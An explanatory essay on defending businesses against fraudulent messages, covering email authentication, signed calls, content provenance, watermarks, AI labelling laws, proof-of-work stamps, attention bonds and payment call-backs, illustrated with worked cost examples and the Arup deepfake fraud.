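The clerk's call to the scaffolding supplier takes five minutes because the clerk has to find someone who can say whether the supplier sent the request. With a digital signature, a computer can check this in a fraction of a second, and the result doesn't depend on how well a thief writes.

The sender's software creates two numbers, a private key that the sender keeps secret and a public key that anyone can look up. To sign a message, the software reduces it to a short number, called a hash, which changes if a single character changes. It then uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature. The recipient's software uses the public key to turn the signature back into a hash, and compares that with the hash it computes from the message that arrived.

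For example, suppose the hash is 4, the private key is 7, and the public key consists of 3 and 33. The sender raises 4 to the seventh power to get 16,384, then divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. The recipient cubes 16 to get 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the hash. If a thief had changed the account number in the message, so that its hash became 5, the remainder would no longer match it. Anyone could break a key this small, so real keys of this type use numbers about 600 digits long.

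The clerk must still confirm that the public key belongs to the supplier, since a thief can create keys too. If this takes one telephone call, the firm spends $3.33 before it saves anything. Most suppliers change banks so rarely that the clerk might as well wait and call when one does. Signatures save more when one check of a key covers many messages, so the widely used systems attach keys to domain names or telephone companies.

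### What an unsigned message tells you

Suppose honest senders sign a share a of their messages, and nobody can sign a harmful one. An unsigned message is then harmful with probability

q/(q + (1 − q)(1 − a))

The accounts office receives 1,000 messages a week, of which ten are harmful. If the clerk trusts signed messages and calls about all the others, the results are:

| Genuine messages with a signature | Chance that an unsigned message is harmful | Calls per week | Weekly result |
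|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1,000 | $16,467 |
| 50% | 2% | 505 | $18,117 |
| 95% | 17% | 60 | $19,602 |
| 99.9% | 91% | 11 | $19,763 |

When half of honest senders sign, the clerk can infer almost nothing from a missing signature. Calling about unsigned messages beats the $19,100 a week from calling only about bank changes only once about 80% of honest senders sign. Above about 99.8%, the office does better by ignoring unsigned messages than by calling about them.

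The assumption that thieves can't sign messages matters a great deal. At 95% coverage, if they can get valid signatures on more than about 6% of their messages, or roughly one every eleven days at this office, it becomes worth calling to check signed messages too.

### How mail servers check a domain

The sender of an email fills in the From line, much as the writer of a letter fills in the return address. Suppose the supplier's addresses end in smithscaffolding.example. A server that receives an email with one of these addresses in the From line can make three checks.

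1. SPF (Sender Policy Framework) checks the machine that delivered the email. The supplier publishes a list of the servers allowed to send its mail in the domain name system, the internet's public directory. The receiving server looks for the machine on that list. But SPF tests a return address that the clerk never sees, and it often fails when somebody forwards the email.
2. DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) checks a signature. The supplier's server signs the text and some of the headers, and the public key is in the same directory. The signature survives forwarding if nobody changes the signed parts. However, a thief could sign with a different domain and still put the supplier's address in the From line.
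3. DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) closes that gap. An email passes only if SPF or DKIM succeeded for the domain in the From line. The supplier also publishes what it wants other servers to do with failures: nothing, put them in the spam folder, or reject them.

A pass shows that the email came through a server the domain's owner had authorised, but not who wrote it or whether a thief had broken into the sender's mailbox. A thief can also register smith-scaffolding.example, set up all three checks and pass every time. Salesforce, which sells email marketing software, concedes that authentication makes impersonation harder but can't stop it.

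The supplier has to publish the records, and the clerk's email provider has to act on them. DMARCguard, a vendor, scanned about 5.5 million popular domains for a 2026 report and found that 30.4% had a DMARC record. The owners of only 12.8% asked other servers to quarantine or reject mail that fails the check, including 6.0% whose owners asked servers to reject it. The owners of about seven domains in eight have given no instruction to stop mail that forges their address. The share of messages covered is probably higher, because large senders account for so much of the mail.

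### What changed when Gmail required authentication

Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* announced requirements for anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses. Google began enforcing them in February 2024, and Yahoo introduced similar rules. PowerDMARC's *Google and Yahoo Updated Email Authentication Requirements for 2026* reports that since November 2025 Gmail has temporarily or permanently rejected mail that breaks the rules.

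Senders responded quickly. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* counts 2.5 million domains that newly set up authentication in the first sixty days of 2024. It also reports Google's finding that Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, a drop of 265 billion in 2024. AutoSPF, another vendor, traces these figures to an industry meeting in October 2024, so they either cover only part of the year or include a forecast.

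Together, the two figures imply that unauthenticated mail fell from about 408 billion messages to 143 billion. The drop equals only about 5% of the unwanted mail Gmail blocks in a year.

The drop also doesn't measure forgery directly. Unauthenticated mail includes legitimate messages from badly configured servers, and Google also reported that 50% more bulk senders had started following its recommended practices, so much of the improvement probably came from honest senders. Their changes still help, because the remaining unauthenticated mail is more suspicious. But the drop doesn't show how many forgers gave up, and some may have registered their own domains instead.

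### Signed telephone calls

A caller can also fake the number that appears on the clerk's telephone. STIR/SHAKEN, the American system for signing calls, makes the caller's telephone company vouch for the number. The company signs a short record of the two numbers and the time, and gives the call one of three grades:

- A: the company knows the customer and knows that the customer may use the number.
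- B: the company knows the customer but not whether the customer may use the number.
- C: the company knows only where the call entered its network.

The recipient's telephone company checks the call's signature before the phone rings. Even a genuine A, the highest attestation rating, doesn't identify the speaker or show why they are calling, and a thief using a prepaid mobile phone could get one.

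Congress required the system in a 2019 law, and it has been deployed for roughly five years, according to *Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty* (Trusty, 2026). Every company that carries a call has to pass the signature along, and older circuits drop it. TNS (2026), which sells call-protection services, reports that 85% of traffic between the largest American carriers was signed in 2025, compared with 17.5% between smaller ones. TNS (2025) reported 86% for large carriers a year earlier, so their share has stopped rising.

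TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025* uses data from carriers that run the company's software. Only 41.7% of calls reached the receiving end with a signature (30.1% at grade A, 3.3% at B and 8.3% at C). If 1% of all calls were harmful and every signed call were honest, an unsigned call would still have only a 1.7% chance of being harmful.

Robocalls, automated calls that usually play a recording, haven't fallen much. TNS found that unwanted robocalls from the seven largest carriers' numbers dropped by 2% in 2023. A change that small could have many causes, and there was no comparison group. Some carriers also sign robocalls, and TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) describes the level of signed robocalls as mostly flat. TNS's summary of its 2026 findings says that people can no longer be so sure a grade A call is legitimate, partly because of spoofing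 and weak signing by smaller carriers.

Gmail could refuse mail from senders who ignored its rules because large, honest senders could comply with them. A telephone company that refused unsigned calls would currently lose more than half its incoming traffic. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator, is instead considering action against companies that sign calls carelessly. Its *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) proposes stricter standards for the three grades and ways to cut off providers that enable illegal calls.

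### Signed photographs and watermarks

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies, publishes a standard for signing images, video and sound. The public name for these signed records is Content Credentials. A camera or editing program records what produced the file and how it was edited, adds a hash of the content, and signs the record. If someone later changes the content without updating the record, the hash no longer matches.

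A valid record proves that the holder of a particular key made those statements about that exact file. It doesn't prove that the scene was real, because somebody can point a signing camera at a fake picture on a screen. For a record to get from the photographer to the reader, camera makers, software companies and websites all have to adopt the standard. Adoption has been patchy. Leica sold the first camera with built-in credentials in 2023, and Google's Pixel 10 phones have attached them to photographs since 2025, but most cameras in use can't create them.

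A watermark is a signal hidden in the content itself. One method for text uses a secret key to sort the possible next words into "green" and "red" halves before the model generates each word, then makes the model more likely to pick green ones. Human writing should be about half green, so someone with the key can count the green words and calculate how unlikely that count would be if a human had written the text.

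A 200-word text written by a person would contain about 100 green words on average, with a standard deviation of about seven. A count of 130, or 65%, would occur by chance in fewer than one in 50,000 such texts. In a 60-word email, the same share is 39 green words, and more than 1% of unmarked emails of that length would have at least that many. If the accounts office's 990 genuine messages were all written by people and 60 words long, the detector would wrongly flag about 14 a week.

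Finding a watermark in a message suggests that a particular company's model wrote it, but is no reason to think the message is harmful. Finding no watermark is even less informative, since rewriting the text can weaken the mark, and a thief who runs a free model at home can leave it out. Still, the companies whose models most people use can add watermarks quickly. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that Anthropic set out in August how it would mark text from its Claude models, and that experts rejected claims that watermarks make AI writing worse.

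### Proving that a sender is a person

A personhood credential lets someone prove to a website that they are a real person without revealing who they are. An issuer, such as a government office, first checks that the applicant is a person who doesn't already have a credential. The applicant's phone then stores a secret number. When the person joins a website, the phone combines this number with the site's name to make a pseudonym, and sends a mathematical proof that the secret belongs to somebody the issuer approved. The pseudonym is always the same at that site, so the person can't open a second account, but it differs from site to site, so two sites can't use it to match their records.

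Someone with a credential may still let software write every word, or rent the credential to somebody else. But if credential holders charge $10 in rent and a site blocks an account after 100 unwanted messages, the sender pays an extra ten cents per message, more than three times the cost of writing it.

Both issuers and websites have to take part, and these credentials are the least established of the five methods. Ordinary email and telephone calls don't use them. World, a project that scans people's irises to make sure nobody enrols twice, had enrolled more than ten million people by 2025. Demand may grow as more institutions require senders to be human. California now does this for comments at local government meetings.

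### Legal duties to label AI output

Both the EU and California now require companies that provide generative AI to mark at least some of its output. These are the main duties as of December 2026:

| | EU AI Act | California AI Transparency Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December 2026 for older ones | 2 August 2026, with changes from 30 September |
| Output that needs a hidden mark | Text, images, audio and video | Images, audio and video |
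| Output that needs a visible label | Deepfakes, and some text on matters of public interest | None |
| Penalty | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $5,000 per violation, with each day counted separately |

The EU postponed only part of its labelling rules. An amendment gave providers of systems already on the market before August four more months to add machine-readable marks (Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light*, 2026). This grace period ended on 2 December (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). The longer delays, to December 2027 and August 2028, apply to high-risk AI systems and not to labels, according to Usercentrics' *The EU AI Act Deal* (2026).

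The duty to mark output covers providers outside the EU if people use their output in the EU, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act*. It doesn't cover tools that only help with editing and don't substantially change what the user put in. More than 180 organisations have signed a voluntary code on how to comply. But common technical standards for marks and detectors are still unfinished, according to 凤凰网科技's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. A mail program may therefore be unable to reliably read every company's mark.

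The visible labels would rarely help the clerk either. The European Commission's *Safer and more transparent AI* (2026) limits the labelling duty for text to material that informs the public on matters of public interest and that no human has reviewed, which excludes a private email about scaffolding. The hidden mark would apply if the thief used a commercial model, but a thief is unlikely to choose a system that complies.

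California also delayed its law, from January to August 2026, and then changed it within weeks. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes the amendment, SB 1000, which took effect immediately on 30 September. SB 1000 extended the law to systems with a million or fewer monthly users and dropped the requirement that providers offer users a visible label. Providers must still embed their name, the system's name and version, the date and time, and a unique identifier, and they must offer a free tool to read this information. Systems designed mainly as assistive technology are exempt until 2029.

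Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) describes the next stages of the rules. From January 2027, large online platforms must detect provenance data and show it to users, and websites that distribute AI systems may not knowingly offer any that don't add the hidden mark. From January 2028, makers of cameras and recorders must let users include provenance data in what they capture.

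### Objections and replies

The most common objection is that knowing who sent a message doesn't show that its claims are true. *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), from the office of Senator Josh Becker, who wrote SB 1000, accepts that transparency alone can't prevent election misinformation or fraud. How much this matters depends on the message. If a supplier asks to be paid into a new bank account, and the request really comes from someone authorised to make it, the clerk has little left to check, because the supplier is entitled to choose its own account. Banks can separately compare the payee's name with the name on the account. If a stranger writes that a new drug works, the reader can use a signature only to identify who is to blame if it doesn't.

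Criminals can also get valid identities, and a $1 domain is enough for about 100 emails. Suppose one scaffolding email in 1,000 succeeds and earns the thief $6,000. Each email is then worth $6 on average, so a domain would have to cost about $600 to remove the profit, which is too much to charge honest small businesses.

A new identity has no history, so the clerk's mail program could compare the sender's domain with those in the supplier file and treat a lookalike domain as an unknown sender. The program would also need to authenticate the domain, because otherwise a thief could forge one already on file. These checks wouldn't catch a thief who had broken into the supplier's real mailbox, so the clerk should still call the supplier to confirm any change of bank details.

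For photographs and video, the weak point is often the website that distributes them. Many sites remove metadata when they process an upload, and ComplianceHub points out that a provider's hidden mark is useless if the platform strips it. Suppose 90% of honest pictures start with a signed record, but platforms remove two thirds of those records. Only 30% of honest pictures then still have one. If 1% of all pictures are harmful and none of those have a signed record, 1.4% of the pictures without a record are harmful.

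California is using legislation to protect data about a file's origin. The Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) announces a ban on deleting digital watermarks. The April 2026 text of a related bill, described in the California State Assembly's *AB 2713* (2026), prohibits large platforms from knowingly stripping provenance data from files that users download. A screenshot would still lose provenance metadata, though a watermark might survive.

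Wider signing disadvantages honest people who can't or won't sign. If 1% of a million messages are harmful and 99.9% of the honest ones are signed, there will be 10,000 harmful messages and 990 unsigned honest ones. A recipient who ignores everything unsigned misses all 990. These may come from whistleblowers, people without identity documents, or small firms that never set up their email properly.

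A signature doesn't have to contain a legal name. Someone can sign every message with the same anonymous key, so the recipient knows the same person is writing again, and a personhood credential can show that a stranger is a real person without naming them. SB 1000 also generally bars verification tools from revealing personal information without consent. None of this helps someone whose first message is unsigned.

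Some recipients should therefore keep reading unsigned messages even when most are harmful. The accounts office should stop once five in six are harmful, but a newspaper that values a genuine tip at $2,000 and spends $50 checking each message should continue until 97.5% are harmful.

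## Making senders pay or risk money

A stranger with no signature or history can still give people a reason to read a message by spending computing time on it, buying a stamp, or putting down a deposit that the recipient can keep if the message is unwelcome. Researchers proposed all of these for email decades ago, mainly to stop bulk spam. Each works only if it burdens honest senders less than dishonest ones.

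### Paying with computing time

*Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (Dwork and Naor, 1992) proposed that a sender's computer should have to solve a puzzle for each email. The solution is a *proof of work*, evidence that the computer did a certain amount of calculation. The puzzle has to be moderately hard to solve and very easy to check. Solving a thousand puzzles also has to take about a thousand times as long as solving one, or bulk senders would do less work per email.

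In one of their puzzles, the sender has to find a square root in arithmetic that keeps only remainders. For example, the sender might need a number whose square leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 23. 6 works, because its square is 36, which is 23 plus 13. Checking an answer takes one multiplication however large the numbers are, while finding the root for a 300-digit prime takes about a thousand multiplications. The puzzle depends on the text, the recipient and the time, so the sender can't use one solution for many emails.

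Dwork and Naor also proposed two exemptions. Recipients could list regular correspondents, who wouldn't have to solve anything. Organisations sending approved bulk mail could pay an authority that held a secret shortcut to the solutions, and the authority could pass the fee on to the recipients.

Adam Back came up with a similar system independently in 1997, and Back (2002), in *Hashcash*, describes an improved version. A Hashcash stamp for an email works like this:

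1. The sender's computer writes a line containing the recipient's address, the date, some random characters and a counter.
2. It computes the hash of that line. If the first 20 binary digits of the hash are all zeros, the line is a valid stamp. Otherwise the computer changes the counter and tries again.
3. The recipient's computer hashes the line once and checks the zeros, the address and the date. It also looks through a list of used stamps, from which it can delete the expired ones.

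Each binary digit has an even chance of being zero, so a stamp takes an average of 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, attempts. That took a computer of the early 2000s about a second. About one stamp in 20 takes more than three times the average. Every extra zero doubles the sender's work, but the recipient still computes only one hash.

### Why hijacked computers were a problem

In *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work* (2004), Laurie and Clayton made two calculations of how hard the puzzles would have to be. They first estimated that an average computer sent about 60 genuine emails a day, not counting mailing lists.

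| | Spammers buy their computers | Spammers hijack a million computers |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Make spam unprofitable at 0.1 cents an email | Reduce spam to 1% of genuine email |
| Daily limit per computer | 2,000 emails | 250 emails |
| Time per puzzle | 43 seconds | 346 seconds |
| Limit compared with average honest use | 33 times | About 4 times |

A computer a spammer bought would cost about $1 a day to run, and the spammer would want to earn another $1 a day from it. At 0.1 cents each, 2,000 emails would bring in that $2. But spammers would choose fast computers, while honest people would use whatever they already had. Even the fairest puzzles then available could be solved four times as fast on some computers as on others, which reduced the margin from 33 to about eight.

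A hijacked computer costs the spammer almost nothing, because its owner pays for the electricity. A puzzle then limits the spammer only by the time it takes to solve. If each email required a 346-second puzzle, a million hijacked computers could send 250 million spam emails a day, equal to 1% of the 25 billion genuine emails sent daily.

Laurie and Clayton then looked at the email logs of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. About 1.6% sent more than four times the average number of emails in a day. Many people turn on a computer and send several emails at once, so a limit of 11 an hour would have inconvenienced 13% of senders.

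These figures apply to a scheme in which every email outside a mailing list requires a solved puzzle, but Dwork and Naor had already exempted regular correspondents. If four in five emails went to people who had exempted the sender, the average computer would have to solve 12 puzzles a day, which would take 69 minutes at 346 seconds each. Many people could tolerate that. But a spammer could forge an exempt address unless the recipient's server could authenticate it, and few servers could in 2004. Laurie and Clayton expected schemes with such exemptions to be complicated and fragile. John Levine reports on his blog, Internet and e-mail policy and practice, that Dwork later agreed hijacked computers made proof of work unusable.

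Liu and Camp (2006), in *When Proof of Work Works*, tried to rescue the idea by making the puzzle's difficulty depend on the sender's record. In their main example, a new sender's computer spends 350 seconds on each of the first 14 emails and ten seconds on each later one. If a filter detects spam, each of the sender's next 14 emails takes 350 seconds again. In a simulation with a filter that caught 99% of spam and wrongly flagged 1% of genuine email, spammers spent an average of 349 seconds per email and honest senders spent 52.

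The average of 52 seconds seems to leave out the starting period. A newcomer's first 14 emails would take 82 minutes, and the first hundred would average about 96 seconds each. The scheme doesn't need a very good filter, though. Even a filter that caught only 30% of spam would have caught at least one of a bulk spammer's previous 14 emails more than 99% of the time, so the spammer would nearly always face the harder puzzle. The scheme works less well against someone who hijacks a computer with a good record and sends a few tailored emails from it.

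Proof of work also adds little to the price of tailored messages. At $1 a day for a computer, a 346-second puzzle adds 0.4 cents to an email that already costs three cents. A puzzle would have to take 43 minutes to double the sender's cost. If one scaffolding email in a thousand succeeds and earns the thief $6,000, a puzzle would have to take six days per email to remove the profit.

Microsoft worked on a version called Penny Black. In 2004 Bill Gates predicted at Davos that spam would not be a problem in two years. Clayton's *Why SPAM exists in 2017* (2017) says Gates was counting on Penny Black, while Campus Technology's *Pay Per Send* (2004) attributes his optimism to electronic postage. Microsoft added proof of work to Outlook but had dropped it by the 2010 version.

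In a 2004 mailing-list message, Back explained that he was using stamps to reduce false alarms, not as a condition of delivery. A filter could treat a stamp as one sign that a message was genuine, so unstamped messages could still get through. SpamAssassin, a widely used filter, treated stamps this way until its developers removed the feature in 2019.

### Stamps that cost money

Money is harder to hijack than idle computing time, and a stamp can cost whatever the seller chooses. *Markets for Attention* (Sunder, Cronin and colleagues, 2002) reported two laboratory experiments in which people who had to pay postage sent fewer emails and chose them more carefully. But recipients didn't treat the postage as a sign that a message was important, which was a problem for the researchers' own proposal. In a Cato Institute article, one of them described a voluntary system in which senders would choose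 how much postage to attach and the recipient would keep it. One of its aims was to help readers recognise the messages that mattered.

In 2006 AOL and Yahoo announced that they would charge bulk senders between a quarter of a cent and one cent per message for direct access to inboxes. According to BU Today's *How to kill spam dead in its tracks*, senders who didn't pay could still send messages, but those had to get past the filters. Charities and campaign groups objected because they depended on large mailings. At one cent per message, a charity would pay $1,000 to reach 100,000 supporters.

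A charge of a quarter of a cent per email would have made Storm's pharmacy spam unprofitable. A million emails brought in $7.86, and postage on them would have cost $2,500, about 318 times as much. But the same charge would hardly matter to someone sending tailored emails that cost three cents each and bring in about 32 cents each.

A flat charge also filters messages by their value to the sender, which may have little to do with their value to the reader. Suppose a passer-by notices a loose plank on the building firm's scaffolding. The firm would badly want to know, but the passer-by gains nothing by writing. A charge of even $1 might stop the warning, but it wouldn't stop a thief who hopes to get $6,000.

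### The attention bond

An *attention bond* is a deposit that a stranger risks to reach a reader. *Information Asymmetry and Thwarting Spam* (Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash, 2004) proposes a version in which the recipient sets the amount in advance and the sender leaves it with a third party. After reading the message, the recipient can keep the money. If the recipient does nothing, the sender eventually gets it back. The recipient can also add the sender to a list of people who no longer need a bond.

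Suppose an advertisement is worth $1 to its sender and costs its reader 15 cents of time. A perfect filter, which never misjudges what the reader wants, would block it. But if the reader asks for a 50-cent bond and keeps it, the reader comes out 35 cents ahead. The sender comes out 47 cents ahead after spending three cents on the message. Any bond between 15 and 97 cents leaves neither worse off than if the filter had blocked the advertisement. A filter can't produce this outcome because it can only accept or reject messages.

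Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash (2006), in *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication*, worked out when a bond does better in general. Let G now be the sender's gain from any message that the recipient reads, and let v be its value to the reader after subtracting the cost of reading it. If the reader always keeps the bond b, the sender writes when G is greater than c + b. The message benefits the two of them together when

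(G − c) + v > 0

The sender knows G but not v, and the reader learns v only by reading the message. If both values are spread evenly over a range, the bond that earns the reader the most is

b = ½ × (highest G − c − average v)

and the bond with the greatest total benefit is simply minus the average v, so that each sender pays for the average harm to the reader.

The next table applies these formulas to 1,000 possible messages, each worth between nothing and $1 to its sender. The reader's result ranges from a loss of 40 cents to a gain of 10 cents per message, and the average is a loss of 15 cents. The table leaves out the cost of sending.

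| | Messages delivered | Senders' gain | Reader's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter or charge | 1,000 | $500 | −$150 | $350 |
| Perfect filter | 200 | $100 | $10 | $110 |
| Tax of 15 cents | 850 | $361 | −$128 | $361, including $128 in tax |
| Bond of 15 cents | 850 | $361 | $0 | $361 |
| Bond of 57.5 cents | 425 | $90 | $181 | $271 |

The reader does much better with a bond than with the perfect filter. But a self-interested reader will ask for 57.5 cents, which keeps out many senders willing to cover the 15-cent cost and reduces the total below what it would be with no defence. Loder and colleagues recognise that greedy readers may set bonds too high. The best tax and the best bond produce the same total here, but only the bond compensates the reader.

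The perfect filter does better than a bond when senders gain very little. If no message were worth more than one cent to its sender, any bond large enough to cover the reader's average loss would stop every message, while the filter would still deliver the 200 that the reader wants. Bonds therefore have the greatest advantage over filters when honest senders gain a lot from messages that readers find only mildly annoying.

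This argument doesn't apply to fraud. The total includes the sender's gain as a benefit, but a thief's gain is money taken from someone else. A filter that blocks the scaffolding email prevents a theft rather than a useful exchange.

#### Returning the money

The table assumes the reader keeps every bond. A reader who returns some of them can charge different senders different amounts. If the bond is $1 and the reader keeps the bonds of 5% of welcome senders and 90% of unwelcome ones, welcome senders pay an average of five cents and unwelcome ones pay 90 cents. A tax can't vary in this way because senders pay it before anyone has read the message.

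The reader also has an incentive to keep the money even when the message was welcome. Loder and colleagues suggest that returning it shows a stranger that the reader wants to hear more, and that a reputation for fairness encourages other useful people to write. They add that a reader who competes for senders' attention, such as an employer looking for applicants, may have to offer better terms. These reasons are weak if nobody else can see whether the reader returned the money and the reader and sender will never deal with each other again.

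Bonds can also help senders choose their readers. Another version of the model has two kinds of advertiser, and each reader may want to hear from only one. A flat tax improves matters only by driving one kind out completely. If readers set bonds of different sizes, advertisers can use them to work out who is interested in what, so both kinds can reach the right people. But a reader with no interest in an offer might copy an interested reader's bond just to collect the money.

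A bond can be negative, meaning the reader pays the sender. Loder and colleagues give expert advice and credit scores as examples of messages that people want but nobody would send for free. The building firm could offer $50 to anyone who reports a loose plank.

### Who should set the price

Anderson and de Palma compared readers who set their own prices with a gatekeeper, such as an email provider, that sets one price and keeps the money. Readers charge too much because they ignore the cost to senders. A gatekeeper also wants a high price but ignores the annoyance to readers. In both cases, the price is high enough that readers no longer receive more messages than they will examine.

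Suppose 100 senders each want to send a reader one message, and the most they would pay falls steadily from $1 for the most eager to zero for the least. A gatekeeper earns the most by charging 50 cents and letting in 50 messages, regardless of whether the reader values them.

| Effect of each message on the reader | Gatekeeper: messages | Gatekeeper: total benefit | Reader sets price: messages | Reader sets price: total benefit |
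|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains 20 cents | 50 | $47.50 | 60 | $54.00 |
| Loses 30 cents | 50 | $22.50 | 35 | $18.38 |
| Loses 80 cents | 50 | −$2.50 | 10 | $1.50 |

The total is larger when the gatekeeper sets the price than when the reader does, provided each message costs the reader between zero and 67 cents. But the reader can still be worse off with a gatekeeper. At 30 cents a message, the gatekeeper earns $25 and the reader loses $15, whereas the reader would earn $12.25 by setting the price.

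### What a $5 bond changes

In the inspection formula, x = (G − c)/(G + b), a bond counts as the penalty for getting caught. With c at three cents, a $5 bond has the following effect:

| Sender's gain from one success | Share to check without a bond | Share to check with a $5 bond |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | 40% | 0.4% |
| $500 | 99.99% | 99.0% |
| $2,500 | 99.999% | 99.8% |

The bond almost ends the need to check messages worth five cents to their senders, but it makes hardly any difference when the sender stands to gain $500. To halve the checks, the bond has to be about as large as the sender's gain, which is $2,500 for the average thief who writes to the accounts office.

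A smaller bond can still help alongside checks. If clerks check everything but miss one harmful message in a hundred, a $26 bond is enough to make that thief lose money on average. The clerks make as many calls as before, but the thief can no longer profit by sending thousands of messages and waiting for a mistake.

Bonds are also a good defence against flooding. The 4,950 harmful messages that would wipe out the office's weekly gain cost only about $149 to send. With a $5 bond, the sender would also forfeit $24,750. The checks would cost the firm about $16,500, so it would earn money from the attack if it could find enough staff to make the calls.

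Requiring a bond doesn't stop a thief who has broken into a real supplier's mailbox, because the supplier would be on the list of senders who don't need one.

### Practical objections

In *Attention Bonds* (2008), Levine argued that a bond system would create more fraud than it prevented. Criminals could invent banks that confirm bonds but never pay them. They could also trick people into writing to them and keep the bonds. For example, a fake job advertisement that drew 1,000 applications, each with a $5 bond, would earn $5,000.

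Levine also thought the payments would cost too much to process. PayPal was handling about 500,000 payments a day, and bonds on one email in a hundred would have required roughly a thousand times as many. Mail servers would also have to check huge numbers of fake bonds attached to spam, without earning anything from them. A system that covered only first-contact messages would need fewer payments, and a single platform could keep the money in users' accounts and avoid dealing with many banks.

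His third objection was that bonds need reliable authentication to ensure that the right people pay and receive the money. Once recipients know who is writing, he argued, they could rely on senders' reputations instead of bonds. Authentication has improved a lot since then, but new senders still have no reputation to check, and a thief can pose as a new sender by buying a $1 domain. A bond gives new senders something to lose from their first message.

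Loder tried to turn the idea into a business with Boxbe, which let people charge marketers for access to their inboxes. Boxbe later dropped the fees and became a free service for screening email. In a *Wall Street Journal* editorial excerpted by Boston University, Van Alstyne and a co-author blamed the wider lack of progress on resistance from users and disputes between email providers over standards.

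### Charges now in use

Single platforms have had more success in collecting such charges because they control both the accounts and the payments. LinkedIn sells credits for messages to people outside a user's network and returns the credit if the recipient replies within 90 days, even if the reply is a polite refusal. The recipient never gets the money, so they have no financial reason to withhold a reply. Loder and colleagues suggested a similar rule, under which forfeited bonds would go to a charity or the government.

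In March 2025 Telegram introduced paid messages, which let users charge strangers for messaging them, in the app's own currency, Stars. The fee is closer to personal pricing than to a bond, because strangers pay the same whether or not they are welcome.

Submission fees apply the same idea to institutions. IJCAI-ECAI 2026, an artificial intelligence conference, charged $100 per paper but waived the fee for a paper if none of its authors had submitted another. A group that submitted ten papers with a shared author would pay $1,000, while someone with a single paper would pay nothing. The fee therefore discourages bulk submissions but not newcomers.

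These schemes are evidence that organisations can collect small charges from strangers. To find out whether the charges improve what recipients read, researchers would have to compare those recipients with similar people whom strangers can message for free.

### Who is priced out

Even a refundable bond keeps out people who can't afford the deposit. Levine pointed out that $2 would be a large part of a week's spending money for someone writing from an internet café in Ghana or Nepal, who might not have a bank account to pay it from. Proof of work has a similar problem, since the puzzles take longest on old computers and phones.

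Large bonds would be hard on small businesses too. If the accounts office asked for a $2,500 bond with each message and wrongly kept one in 200, an honest supplier would lose $12.50 per message on average. A small scaffolding firm also might not be able to spare $2,500 for the week the clerk took to answer.

People who write to help someone else have the least reason to pay. The passer-by who saw the loose plank may not trust the building firm to return $5, and a whistleblower may not want to leave a payment record. Offering a reward would bring in more of these reports, but also more from people who only want the money. The free software project curl has stopped paying for bug reports and decided not to charge people to submit them.

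Recipients can limit the harm by asking for money only when a message looks suspicious. Gardner-Stephen suggested this for proof of work in *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, requiring puzzles only for email that resembles spam. If the accounts office asked for a bond only on messages its filter flagged, and the filter wrongly flagged 1% of genuine ones, about ten honest senders a week would have to put down money instead of 990. The office could also let those ten wait for a free check.

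## Delaying payments and deciding who bears the loss

A defender can also let a message through and delay the requested action. The building firm loses money only when its bank sends the payment and a thief moves it on, not when the scaffolding email arrives or the clerk believes it. Until then, anyone who spots the fraud can stop it, but afterwards the money is usually gone. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) found that British banks whose customers had paid scammers recovered only 16% of the losses that qualified for a refund.

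### How spammers depended on a few banks

Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011), in *Click Trajectories*, looked for the part of the spam business that sellers would find hardest to replace. They collected nearly a billion links from spam between August and October 2010 and made more than 100 purchases from the sites. In one example, an email advertising Viagra led to a site with a Russian web address, hosted in Brazil. A computer in Turkey took the order, a bank in Azerbaijan took the payment, and the package came from India ten days later.

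Sellers could quickly move to a new web address or computer when the old one was blocked, but they had far fewer choices of bank. In a study by Levchenko and colleagues, a handful of banks handled payments for 95% of the drugs, replica goods and software. One Azerbaijani bank handled over 60% of the researchers' own purchases, according to the project's ICIR page. According to a Dark Reading headline, three banks handled most spam-driven sales. Card networks could fine or expel such banks, but the researchers concluded that any pressure the networks were applying was too weak to stop the trade.

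Those sellers needed a bank that would accept card payments month after month. The scaffolding thief needs an account only long enough to pass on one transfer, so cutting off a few banks wouldn't be enough. But the money still has to go through the firm's bank and the thief's, and either can delay it.

### What would have stopped the Arup fraud

In January 2024 a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British design and engineering firm, received a message, apparently from the chief financial officer in Britain, about a secret transaction. Fortune (2024) reports that the employee was suspicious at first, but then joined a video call with deepfakes (computer-generated imitations) of the finance chief and other colleagues. The employee then made 15 transfers to five bank accounts over a week, according to the South China Morning Post. They totalled HK$200 million, or about $25.6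 million. Police heard about the fraud on 29 January (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024), after all the money had gone.

Dezeen reports that the employee discovered the fraud by raising the transaction with head office. A *call-back* to head office, on a number already on file, would probably have exposed it before the first transfer. The thieves had arranged the video call, so it wasn't an independent check, though it may have felt like one. If a call takes $3.33 of the clerk's time, calling about a $25.6 million request is worthwhile when more than one such request in 7.7 million is fraudulent. A demand for secrecy discourages people from calling, so the call-back rule has to cover directors' requests too, or a junior employee will have to decide whether to doubt the boss.

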